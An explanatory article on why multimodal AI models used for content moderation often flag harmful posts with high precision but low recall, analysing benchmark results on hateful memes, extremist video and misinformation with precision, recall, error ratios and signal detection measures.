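# Conservative prediction in large multimodal models and missed labels in content moderation

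## Precision, recall and what makes a prediction conservative

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Platforms have automated part of this work for years, first with keyword lists and later with classifiers that learn to detect one kind of harm from examples. A newer option is the large multimodal model, which takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. The operator gives the model an item, such as a meme or video, along with a written policy, and the model returns labels such as "hateful" or "violent".

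Moderation policies can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. They then gave Bluesky's rules to several multimodal models and had them label real posts. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization*, used a more compact set-up in which the model receives a video and the definitions of six harmful categories, and must answer true or false for each. Researchers call this multi-label classification because one item can have no labels, one or several. About a quarter of the harmful videos in that test had more than one. Some smaller models are built only for moderation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that applies whatever policy the operator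 supplies and can name the categories an item violates.

Some multimodal models are nearly always right when they label something hateful, but they leave most of the hateful material unlabelled. This is conservative prediction, which means assigning a label so sparingly that precision is high, recall is low and missed cases far outnumber false alarms. Many models do not predict conservatively. On a random sample of Bluesky posts, the leading models that Majumdar and colleagues tested found 58% to 67% of the unsafe posts, and roughly half or more of their flags were wrong.

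### Counting the errors

In an example set of 1,000 posts, human annotators give 100 the label "hate". A model flags 21 posts as hateful, and the annotators agree with 20 of those flags. Those 20 are true positives (TP), and the other is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. The 80 hateful posts the model missed are false negatives (FN), and the 899 harmless posts it correctly left unflagged are true negatives (TN). The usual measures all come from these four counts.

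| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of flags that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 20/21 = 95.2% |
| Recall: share of hateful posts that the model flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 20/100 = 20% |
| False negative rate (miss rate) | FN / (TP + FN) | 80/100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1/900 = 0.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are correct | (TP + TN) / all posts | 919/1,000 = 91.9% |
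| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 40/121 = 0.33 |
| Error ratio | FN / FP | 80/1 = 80 |

Accuracy is the figure most people ask for first, but it hides missed posts when harmful ones are rare. A model that missed four hateful posts in five still scored 91.9%, only slightly above the 90% that a model would score by never flagging anything. The problem gets worse as the harm gets rarer. Annotators judged only 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts unsafe, so flagging nothing would be 97.3% accurate there. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, demonstrated the problem with a crude keyword filter on 1.7 million news-site comments. The filter reached nearly 95% accuracy with a precision of 58% and a recall of 33%, while flagging nothing would have been about 94% accurate.

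The point has some legal weight because the EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. The European Commission's later *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* specifies accuracy, precision and recall, but *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that it leaves "accuracy" undefined. Platforms had to start collecting the data in July 2025, with the first harmonised reports due in early 2026. The template requests these figures "for automatically removed content", which is enough to calculate precision, but calculating recall also requires finding the harmful posts that stayed up.

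That search takes a lot of work. Annotators can check precision by reading a sample of flagged posts, but misses are scattered among harmless posts, perhaps one in a thousand. A conservative moderator can therefore look excellent on precision for a long time while its misses go largely unmeasured. Wei and colleagues suggest grouping the unflagged posts by a classifier's score and sampling from each group, which saved up to half of the annotation work in their simulation. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a check that takes less work but gives only a lower bound on misses. It counts the posts that the system left up and the platform later removed under the same rules after users reported them, minus any removals that were mistaken.

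F1 does better than accuracy because it ignores the true negatives that inflate accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. FP and FN enter the formula only as a sum, so for a given label and number of true positives, F1 stays the same however the errors split between the two, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) sets out formally. A model with 20% precision and 95% recall would get the same F1 of 0.33 as the one in the example. Accuracy can also hide this split, as Hu (2026) shows in *Safety-Flag* for text-only moderation on test sets with about as many harmful as benign items. Accuracy was nearly equal for gpt-4.1-mini (84.7%) and Gemma-2-9B (82.7%), but gpt-4.1-mini missed 25% of harmful items and raised false alarms on 6% of benign ones, while Gemma-2-9B missed 8% and raised false alarms on 27%.

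### The error ratio

Dividing misses by false alarms shows the direction at once. A ratio of 1 means equally many of each; anything far above 1 points to conservative prediction. The ratio also follows from published precision (P) and recall (R), with no need for the raw counts. Since FN = TP(1 − R)/R and FP = TP(1 − P)/P, the true positives cancel:

FN/FP = P(1 − R) / (R(1 − P))

For the keyword filter, this ratio is about 2.8. Yang and colleagues call the measure the "error type ratio". The largest value in their comparison was 102, for the large multimodal model Qwen3-VL-235B on hateful and extremist content, where it had 96% precision and 21% recall.

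The test contained 129 videos with that label, so the percentages correspond to 27 found, 102 missed and one false alarm. Misses clearly outnumber false alarms, but the exact ratio between them depends on a single video. A second false alarm would have halved it to 51, and with no false alarms it would be undefined. The formula is also sensitive to rounding. Rounding the precision in the worked example to 95% changes the answer from 80 to 76.

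Precision and the ratio of misses to false alarms also depend on how common hate is. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts are hateful and the model keeps the same miss rate and false positive rate, it finds 2, misses 8 and raises about 1.1 false alarms. Precision drops to roughly 65% and the ratio to 7, so comparing ratios across datasets is risky. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Beyond Hate* by subtracting the false positive rate from the false negative rate, since neither rate depends on how common hate is. They trained LLaVA-1.6, an open multimodal model, on memes labelled hateful or neutral. It had 73% accuracy, a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 75%, a difference of 0.74, which they describe as a "strongly conservative decision rule". GPT-5.1, which they used without such training, had a difference of −0.05, a slight lean towards false alarms.

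### Catching the item and missing the label

When posts can have several labels, a model can make errors that don't show up if we only check whether it recognizes harmful posts. Suppose 100 posts are both hateful and violent, and the model marks all of them as violent and none as hateful. It has correctly identified every post as harmful, and its recall for violence is 100%. But its recall for hate is zero, so a team that handles hate speech would receive none of the posts.

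How bad this looks depends on how the scores are averaged. Micro averaging pools the counts from all labels first. Here that gives 100 true positives, 100 false negatives and no false positives, so precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 0.67. Macro averaging computes a score for each label and then takes the mean, which gives an F1 of 0.5. The gap widens when one label is rare. If 1,000 posts were violent and only 20 of them were also hateful, the same behavior would produce a micro recall of 98% and a macro recall of 50%. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends macro scores to reveal such an imbalance and per-class results to locate it. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that two formulas share the name "macro F1". One averages the F1 scores, and the other combines averaged precision with averaged recall. The results can differ by as much as 0.5,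 so readers need to know which formula was used.

For each item, the Jaccard index divides the number of labels that both the model and the annotators assigned by the number that either assigned. These scores are then averaged over items. Each post in the example scores one half, but would score zero on exact match, which requires the whole set of labels to be right. Per-label accuracy again makes a model look better, because most labels are absent from most items and guessing "absent" is usually correct. In *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification* (2025), a text classifier averaged about 97% accuracy per label but got the full set right for only 31% of items.

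Jaccard can also reward a model for assigning no labels. When an item has no labels and the model assigns none, the fraction is 0/0, and *Seq2Emo for Multi-label Emotion Classification Based on Latent Variable Chains Transformation* (2019), for example, counts that as a perfect 1. This convention probably explains a strange result in Yang and colleagues. GuardReasoner-VL, a safety model trained on text and still images, scored 19.9 out of 100 on Jaccard for video but only 1.2 on micro F1. Of the 820 test videos, 170 were harmless, so a model that assigned no labels to any video would score 20.7 on Jaccard under this convention.

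On the same test, InternVL3.5-38B, a much stronger model, reached an F1 of 85.8 for detecting whether a video was harmful, but a macro F1 of 53.6 across the six categories. The model may have left labels out, or it may have replaced correct labels with wrong ones, with each replacement adding one false negative and one false positive. Only recall and precision for each category can distinguish missing labels from wrong ones.

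### Weak discrimination or a strict criterion

A model can have low recall because it cannot tell hateful posts from harmless ones, or because it tells them apart quite well but requires too much evidence before flagging a post. These problems have different remedies.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, gives each of these a number. Imagine that every post produces some amount of evidence for hate, higher on average for hateful posts, and that the model flags whatever exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in units of their spread, is the sensitivity d′. The position of the cut-off relative to their midpoint is the criterion c. With H for recall, FA for the false positive rate and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*,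 give the standard estimates:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

A positive c means a reluctance to say yes. The model with 20 hits and one false alarm has a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about 1.95. Taken at face value, that is decent discrimination behind a very strict cut-off. Moving the cut-off to the midpoint would let the same model catch about 87 of the 100 hateful posts, at the price of some 120 false alarms. (Whether that is a good trade depends on which error costs more.)

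But the calculation assumes that the scores of hateful posts follow a single bell curve with the same spread as that of the harmless ones. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 hateful posts contain open slurs and 80 attack a group by hint or joke. A different model could reach the same 95% precision and 20% recall by detecting the slurs and scoring the other 80 no differently from harmless posts. Loosening its cut-off enough to flag half of those 80 would also flag half of the 900 harmless posts, giving 60 hits, 450 false alarms and 12% precision. One pair of precision and recall figures cannot distinguish this model from the first.

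If a model reports graded confidence, each confidence level can serve as a cut-off with its own hit and false alarm rates, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains. Plotting these pairs of rates gives a curve, which also shows whether the model's scores for hateful and harmless posts have unequal spreads. The area under the curve measures how well the model ranks hateful posts above harmless ones, regardless of the cut-off it actually uses. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether language models can recognise AI-written text, derives sensitivity from that area and measures the criterion separately.

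There is good evidence that a model's criterion and its ability to separate the classes can vary separately, although it comes from text models doing other tasks. On a test of when to call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found two models with almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), even though one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the standing instructions of 13 models and recorded which requests they refused. The type of instruction had a clear effect on the criterion and a much smaller one on the ability to separate safe from unsafe requests (partial η², a measure of how much variation a factor accounts for, was 0.29 against 0.08). The three commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so this result rests mostly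 on the open models.

A model that appears to apply a strict criterion may instead be biased toward the word "no". Dong and colleagues tested 16 models for this by also asking their questions in reverse, so that "no" meant "act". In four of them, this bias explained most of the apparent reluctance to act. The same bias could affect answers to a moderation prompt that asks for true or false on every category.

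### Two meanings of "conservative"

In moderation research, a conservative model is one that flags less readily. Wei and colleagues use the word this way when they describe raising a classifier's cut-off, and Majumdar and colleagues do so when more detailed instructions make models flag fewer posts. Research on chatbot refusals can reverse the meaning. Dong and colleagues write that too conservative a criterion leads a model to refuse benign requests, because they count agreeing to act as the "yes". Gupta and Tanwisuth instead count refusal as the "yes", so their models become more "liberal" as they refuse more. In everyday speech, a conservative filter is often one that blocks uncertain cases, which would give it high recall and many false alarms.

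## Where low recall has been measured

Most of the evidence for conservative prediction comes from zero-shot tests, in which researchers give a model written instructions but no labelled examples or training on the task. Yang and colleagues report the most detailed results for video, scoring two large open models separately on six kinds of harm. Other groups have tested models on memes, on videos that advertisers want to avoid and on TikTok feeds. The results differ a lot between tests, and even within one test a model can miss most cases of one kind of harm and flag another kind far too readily.

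### Six kinds of harmful video

The test set, SafeWatch-Bench-Real, has 820 videos, of which 650 are harmful. Each model received one frame per second and had to write out its reasoning before answering. The numbers of misses and false alarms below are calculated from the precision, recall and error ratio that Yang and colleagues published. Summed across the six labels, these counts give the same micro F1 that the paper reports for each model, so they are very probably right.

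| Label | Qwen3-VL-235B: precision / recall | Misses / false alarms | InternVL3.5-38B: precision / recall | Misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92% / 77% | 43 / 12 | 88% / 85% | 25 / 18 |
| Harassment and bullying | 79% / 45% | 52 / 11 | 57% / 19% | 57 / 10 |
| Violence | 55% / 69% | 65 / 118 | 57% / 88% | 18 / 106 |
| Misinformation | 96% / 23% | 79 / 1 | 94% / 20% | 70 / 1 |
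| Illegal activities | 80% / 58% | 48 / 16 | 71% / 87% | 10 / 27 |
| Hate and extremism | 96% / 21% | 102 / 1 | 95% / 16% | 96 / 1 |

Both models predict conservatively on hate and extremism and on misinformation, with one false alarm for each label. The error ratios are unreliable because each depends on a single false alarm, but the low recall estimates are much more reliable. Qwen3-VL's recall on the 129 extremist videos is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 29%.

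On violence, by contrast, false alarms were the main error. Only 55% of Qwen3-VL's violence flags were correct, and it raised nearly twice as many false alarms as it missed videos. InternVL found 88% of the violent videos but raised 106 false alarms. Both models handled sexual content fairly well. InternVL's result for harassment is harder to classify. Its recall of 19% is similar to its recall on extremism, but 10 of its 23 flags were wrong. An error rate that high on so few flags means the model has trouble recognising harassment, whatever its cut-off.

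Pooling the six labels hides most of this imbalance. In total, Qwen3-VL had 389 misses and 159 false alarms, or only 2.4 misses per false alarm. Hate and misinformation account for 181 of the misses and two of the false alarms, while violence alone accounts for 118 of the false alarms.

The prompt's instruction to answer true "ONLY for the most relevant categories" may have lowered recall for both models, since a quarter of the harmful videos have more than one label. The instruction can't explain all the missing labels, because it also applied to violence and sexual content.

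InternVL's figures are also incomplete. On extremism, its 18 correct flags and 96 misses add up to 114 videos, but the test set has 129. Every label has a similar shortfall, and in total InternVL's results cover 667 of the 840 labels that annotators assigned, compared with 838 for Qwen3-VL. Yang and colleagues don't explain the gap. One guess is that InternVL returned answers in the wrong format for some videos or failed to process them.

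The missing videos affect some conclusions more than others. InternVL's recall on extremist videos would be 26% if it had found all 15 of the missing ones and 14% if it had found none, so it misses most extremist videos either way. Its recall on misinformation would be between 17% and 31%. For illegal activities, though, the range is 59% to 91%, so its apparent lead over Qwen3-VL could almost disappear. InternVL's overall micro F1 of 64.1 also comes from the reduced set, so it is unsafe to rank it above Qwen3-VL, which scored 62.1.

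Yang and colleagues ran the same models on a second set, XD-Violence, whose labels are fighting, shooting, riots, abuse, car accidents and explosions. They did not publish these models' precision and recall on it, but the minimum recall can be calculated from F1. Even with perfect precision, recall cannot be lower than F1 / (2 − F1). Qwen3-VL scored an F1 of 95.4 for telling violent videos from harmless ones, so it caught at least 91% of the violent videos. Its micro F1 of 78.0 across the six labels means a pooled recall of at least 64%. Recall could still be low for a single rare label (only 11 test videos show abuse), but these results show no sign that the model is generally conservative. The labels name events that a camera can record, whereas extremism and misinformation usually depend on what a video claims or promotes.

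### Hateful memes

In *AHA-MEMES*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of zero-shot results on hate. They collected Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X, and had native speakers label 5,000 of them. A meme counted as hateful if it attacked people, directly or indirectly, over a protected characteristic such as religion, nationality or sex. Rude jokes with no such target counted as not hateful. The annotators agreed closely on which memes were hateful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

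The test portion has 1,000 memes, of which 337 are hateful. Kmainasi and colleagues reported recall and accuracy but not precision. Because the class sizes are known, recall gives the number of misses and accuracy gives the total number of errors. Subtracting the misses from the total errors gives the number of false alarms.

| Model | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
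| Gemini-2.5-pro | 154 | 183 | 43 | 78% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 107 | 230 | 27 | 80% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 242 | 17 | 85% | 28% |
| SmolVLM-Instruct | 77 | 260 | 181 | 30% | 23% |
| Fanar-2-Oryx-IVU | 52 | 285 | 15 | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 35 | 302 | 4 | 90% | 10% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 32 | 305 | 13 | 71% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26 | 311 | 13 | 67% | 8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21 | 316 | 8 | 72% | 6% |

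None of the nine models found half of the hateful memes. InternVL3.5-8B reached an accuracy of 67.6%, barely above the 66.3% that it would have scored by flagging nothing. Knowledge of Arabic did not solve the problem either, since Fanar, a model built for Arabic, found only 15%. (The paper lists Gemini-2.5-Flash among the models it tested but reports results for Gemini-3.5-flash, so it is unclear which version produced that row.)

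SmolVLM, a small open model, differs from the others because its low recall doesn't come from caution. It flagged only 23% of the hateful memes and 27% of the harmless ones, which is slightly worse than flagging at random.

The three commercial models' recall ranges from 10% to 46%, but the standard signal detection formulas give them similar sensitivity, with a d′ of about 1.25 for Gemini-3.5-flash and 1.4 for both GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-pro. Their criteria differ much more, at 1.9 for Gemini-3.5-flash, 1.3 for GPT-5 and 0.8 for Gemini-2.5-pro. On these estimates, the models separated hateful from harmless memes about equally well and differed mainly in how much evidence they required before flagging one. The estimates are rough because they assume equally spread bell curves, and the one for Gemini-3.5-flash rests on just four false alarms.

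A d′ of 1.4 isn't impressive, however. If the assumptions hold, a model with that sensitivity would have to flag nearly 30% of the harmless memes to find 80% of the hateful ones. The strict criterion explains why GPT-5 missed so many hateful memes and raised so few false alarms, but relaxing the criterion would not make GPT-5 a good detector of Arabic hate.

The two small Qwen3-VL models have the same number of parameters, but the "Instruct" version found four times as many hateful memes as the "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers. This single comparison can't establish that reasoning lowers recall. Kmainasi and colleagues found that asking the commercial models for a rationale barely changed the models' scores on the hateful-or-not question. Every model examined made more errors on memes with more text, and the increase was steepest for Gemini-3.5-flash.

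Changing the question had a bigger effect. In a second task, the models had to name the type of content, with labels such as mocking, incitement, slurs and contempt for hateful memes and humor or sarcasm for the rest. Gemini-2.5-pro had used the general label "hateful" sparingly on the same memes, but it now assigned several of the hateful types, including "mocking" and "slurs", too often. This raised its recall and lowered its precision. GPT-5 assigned labels more conservatively on both tasks.

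These recall figures may be somewhat too high. Before annotation, Kmainasi and colleagues used another multimodal model, Gemma-3-12B, to raise the share of hateful memes in the sample. If that step missed hateful memes that are hard for models to detect, recall on an ordinary collection of Arabic memes would be even lower.

#### English memes

Tests on English memes show a weaker version of the pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 memes, half of them hateful, from the Hateful Memes Challenge, a 2020 benchmark in which many memes are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined. Qwen2-7B had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.34, so it missed about 165 of the 250 hateful memes and wrongly flagged about 36 others. GPT-4o-mini had almost the same precision, 0.69, but a higher recall of 0.51.

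The 70% precision depends heavily on the balanced sample. Qwen2-7B flagged about 14% of the harmless memes. On a platform where 5% of memes were hateful, only about one in nine flags from a model with those error rates would be correct. The model would miss most of the hateful memes and also overwhelm moderators with false alarms, whereas Qwen3-VL raised only one false alarm on extremist videos.

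The older LLaVA-7B did little better than chance, flagging 38% of the hateful memes and 34% of the harmless ones. The published zero-shot figures for the fourth model, Claude 3 Haiku, are inconsistent and best left aside, because no set of counts on a balanced sample of 500 fits the precision and recall given for both classes.

All four are old and mostly small models, so they say little about stronger ones.

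### Videos that advertisers avoid

Low recall also occurs with labels unrelated to hate. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested six models on "brand safety", or keeping advertisements away from content that the advertiser finds unsuitable, even if it breaks no platform rule. They work for Zefr, a brand-safety company. Their 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram cover three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content.

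| Death, injury and military conflict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 89% | 76% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 86% | 95% |
| Human reviewers | 98% | 96% |

GPT-4o missed about 99 of the 276 videos that belonged in this category and wrongly flagged about 11 of the other 224. Given the same videos and policy, Gemini-2.0-Flash missed about 14 and wrongly flagged about 43. GPT-4o's recall was 92% in both of the other categories, so its low recall was specific to this one.

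GPT-4o's misses are more surprising given the test's design. Levi and colleagues turned the policy into yes/no questions and counted a video as positive if the model answered yes to any of them, which should favor recall. They also switched off the providers' safety filters where settings allowed, so the services wouldn't reject violent material.

But Gemini received the video file, while the GPT models received still frames taken at changes of shot. When Levi and colleagues supplied only text, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash had nearly equal F1 scores in this category, 0.77 and 0.79. With the visuals added, Gemini scored 0.91 and GPT-4o scored 0.76. Levi and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may reason better about text and so rely less on visuals, or that Gemini may understand the visual content better, probably because it can process video directly. The nearly equal text scores support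 the second explanation. If it is right, GPT-4o may have missed injuries and weapons that the stills showed poorly, and its high precision would be weak evidence of how readily it flags what it does recognise.

The human scores also warrant some caution. Professional reviewers supplied the labels, and a senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample of the same reviews. People may be more likely to accept an existing decision than to reach the same one when labeling the video afresh. Still, the reviewers' recall of 96% suggests that people can find this material in a one-minute clip without raising many false alarms.

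### An audit of TikTok

Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, wanted to estimate how much harmful content TikTok serves to users of different ages in France, Italy and Sweden. They first checked four models against human labels. Two native speakers in each country labelled 100 videos under 13 categories based on TikTok's guidelines and settled their disagreements together. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received eight frames, the caption and a transcript, performed best.

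Gemini returned a usable answer for 290 videos. It found 52 of the 100 harmful ones, missed 48 and raised 24 false alarms. Saffari and Pierri describe this as "conservative on harm", and misses were twice as common as false alarms. But Gemini still flagged about one in eight harmless videos, and its precision was only 68%, well short of the roughly 95% in the clearest cases.

Gemini's performance also varied by country. Precision was 80% and recall 60% in Italy, compared with 62% and 51% in Sweden and 50% and 33% in France. The French figures are very uncertain because the sample contained only about 20 harmful videos. Gemini did not combine low recall with precision above 80% in any of the three countries.

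Weak discrimination accounts for much of this. The estimated d′ is about 1.2, and at that sensitivity a looser cut-off that caught 80 of the 100 harmful videos would also flag around 70 of the 190 harmless ones. The labels are also part of the difficulty. The two annotators had an average kappa of 0.54 before they discussed their disagreements, and the model's kappa against the final labels was 0.42. When people disagree this much about what is harmful, some of a model's misses will be videos that another pair of annotators would have labelled harmless. This explanation applies less to the Arabic memes, because their annotators agreed closely.

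A second result in the audit suggests that the form of the input matters. On 5,108 other videos, Gemini flagged 33.6% when it received the full video without a caption and 29.7% when it received eight frames with the caption and transcript. Saffari and Pierri had no human labels for those videos, so they could not tell which rate was more accurate. On the labelled sample, the eight-frame version agreed slightly better with the annotators.

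### Low recall without images

A model can show the same pattern on text alone. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to predict which comments moderators had removed from 30 Reddit communities. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.38, or about seven misses for every false alarm. GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.44. Low recall therefore doesn't require difficulty reading images, although that difficulty may still contribute when a model handles memes or video.

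The label here covers much more than hate. Moderators remove comments for being off-topic, adding nothing to the discussion or breaking one community's customs, which a general-purpose model may have no way of knowing. Moderators are also inconsistent. Some of GPT-4o's misses are probably harmless comments that broke a local rule, so the result is weak evidence about hate speech in text. Unlike GPT-4o, the small text models that Goyal and colleagues trained on past removals had higher recall than precision.

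GPT-4o had lower recall than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini in both this test and the brand-safety test of violent content, so a larger model evidently does not always have higher recall.

### Which combinations show the pattern

Precision is a poor measure for comparing results across these tests because the share of harmful items ranges from about an eighth to a half. The table below compares miss rates and false positive rates instead. A conservative model has a high miss rate and a very low false positive rate.

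| Model | Label and material | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-flash | Hate, Arabic memes | 90% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Hate and extremism, video | 79% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Misinformation, video | 77% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | Hate, Arabic memes | 72% | 3% |
| Qwen2-7B | Hate, English memes | 66% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | Removed Reddit comments, text | 62% | 8% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Hate, Arabic memes | 54% | 6% |
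| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Any harm, TikTok video | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Death, injury and conflict, video | 36% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Violence, video | 31% | 19% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Death, injury and conflict, video | 5% | 19% |

The clear cases of conservative prediction are Qwen3-VL-235B on extremism and misinformation, and Gemini-3.5-flash and GPT-5 on Arabic memes. InternVL3.5-38B is also a clear case on the same two video labels, even allowing for its missing results. So are most of the small open models on Arabic memes, though their precision is closer to 70% or 80%. GPT-4o on Reddit comments and Gemini-2.5-pro on Arabic memes are milder cases. Qwen2-7B on English memes and Gemini 2.5 Flash on TikTok miss a lot, but they raise too many false alarms to be well described as conservative.

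Knowing the developer, or that the label is "hate", isn't enough to predict the result. Google's models found 95% of the violent videos in one test and 10% of the hateful memes in another. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 72% of the hateful Arabic memes, while GPT-5.1 had nearly balanced errors on the memes that Herrmann and colleagues used. The leading models that Majumdar and colleagues tested on Bluesky found most of the unsafe posts and raised many false alarms. These comparisons can't show what caused the differences, because the model version, language, label definition and prompt, among other things, all changed at once.

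The comparison between labels in SafeWatch-Bench is cleaner because the model, videos and prompt are the same. Qwen3-VL's false positive rate was more than a hundred times higher for violence than for extremism, which is strong evidence that one model can have very different operating points for different labels. But this evidence comes from one dataset, and there are now newer models than those in the table, so an operator would need to measure recall again for the model, labels and prompt it uses.

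## Why models leave out second and third labels

A model that answers in text writes its labels one after another, and each one affects what it writes next. So it may stop after the most obvious label even when it could have recognised the others. Studies of text classification give this explanation some support, but it fits some of the missing labels in moderation tests much better than others.

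### One token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to one, so any gain for one token is a loss for the rest. Suppose a model is about to write the first label for a video. It scores "violence" at 5, "hate" at 4 and "bullying" at 2, and all other tokens have negligible probabilities. "Hate" then has a probability of 26%. If the footage were bloodier and "violence" scored 7, the probability of "hate" would drop to 5%, although the evidence for hate hadn't changed. Even when a video is clearly both violent and hateful, the two labels can't both have probabilities above 50%.

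The model can still add a second label. After writing "violence", it calculates new probabilities, and "hate" may now be the most likely label. But the model can also end the list. If it gives 60% to a closing bracket and 40% to a comma, and always picks the more likely token, the list ends there, no matter how likely "hate" would have been after the comma.

### Three output formats

Operators can ask for labels in at least three ways, and the competition differs in each.

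| Output format | What competes at each step | How a correct label goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Free list of labels | All the labels, and the end of the list | The model ends the list too early or writes a different label |
| True/false field for each label | "True" and "false" for one label | The model writes "false", perhaps because of its earlier reasoning or answers |
| Separate question for each label | "Yes" and "no" for one label | The model answers "no" without seeing its other answers |

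A free list of labels is short and inexpensive to generate, but the model can skip a label without evaluating it. True/false fields require an answer for every label and let an operator read a score from each answer. The answers aren't independent, though. By the fifth field, the context already contains four answers and often a paragraph of the model's own reasoning. If that reasoning identified one main problem, the remaining answers may just repeat that conclusion. Asking about each label separately removes this influence, but six labels then take six calls, each with the video attached.

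### Near-certainty about one label

*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how models write label sets. It records the probabilities that Llama 3 models gave to the possible labels at each step of writing a free list of labels. Two of its four datasets cover emotions. One consists of tweets with 11 possible labels, and the other is GoEmotions, whose 27 emotions the study merges into seven. A third dataset covers six moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, in Reddit posts. The fourth, Boxes, is a synthetic puzzle in which the model tracks which objects are in which box. The models had 8 or 70 billion parameters and included base models, versions trained to follow instructions and, for most tasks, versions fine-tuned on the task itself. Each prompt contained ten worked examples.

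The larger and fine-tuned models usually put nearly all the probability on one label, wrote it, and then put nearly all the probability on another. On the tweets, the smallest base model most often gave its top label a probability of about 40%, while the 70B instruction-following and fine-tuned models often gave theirs close to 100%. The pattern was even stronger on Boxes, where the right answer is objective.

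The label a model ranked second was a poor guide to the label it wrote next. When a model wrote another label, it skipped the one it had previously ranked second in 48% to 69% of cases on the tweets, depending on the model, and in 22% to 50% on GoEmotions. In 78% to 90% of those cases on the tweets, and 91% to 99% on GoEmotions, the model never wrote the skipped label at all. The probabilities were also of little use for predicting when a model would stop, because they mostly looked the same whether it was writing its last label or had more to come.

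Near-certainty at each step is weaker evidence than it may seem that a model neglects other labels. The probability measures how likely the model is to write a label next, not whether the label applies. A model that always listed the clearest label first could assign 99% probability to its next word and still go on to write a complete list.

In a second test, Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict a model's label set from its activations while it was writing the first label. For the 70B instruction-following model on GoEmotions, the probes had an F1 of 0.86 for all the labels the model wrote but only 0.44 for those after the first. This suggests that the model often hadn't selected a second label when it wrote the first. The drop was much smaller on the tweets, from 0.84 to 0.76, so the effect depends on the task.

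Larger models concentrated their probability more but also ranked the labels better. On the moral dataset, when the runner-up appeared in the list, the 70B instruction-following model wrote it second about 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for the 8B version. Fine-tuning concentrated the probability further.

The models evidently copied the number of labels partly from the examples in the prompt. As Ma and colleagues raised the share of the ten examples that had several labels, the share of outputs with several labels rose roughly in step. Ma and colleagues suspect that most classification tasks in the models' training had a single answer, which would make one label the default when the prompt gives no examples. They didn't test this against the training data.

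Applying these results to multimodal moderation requires an inference, because all four tasks used text, all the models came from one family, and none of the labels concerned harm. Multimodal models also generate their answers token by token, so something similar is likely when an operator asks for a free list of labels. But the clearest cases of conservative prediction on video come from Yang and colleagues, who used true/false fields. "Hate" didn't have to compete with "violence" for a place in a list, so the competition that Ma and colleagues measured can't explain those cases, at least not directly.

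### Too few answers, and whether separate questions help

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *SATA-BENCH* that models also pick too few answers on multiple-choice questions. They used 1,604 "select all that apply" questions on topics including law, medicine, news and toxic comments. Every question had at least two correct answers, and models were told this in the prompt, but 25 of the 27 text models selected too few options on average. Llama 3.1 70B had a precision of 90% and a recall of 61%, and picked about one option too few per question.

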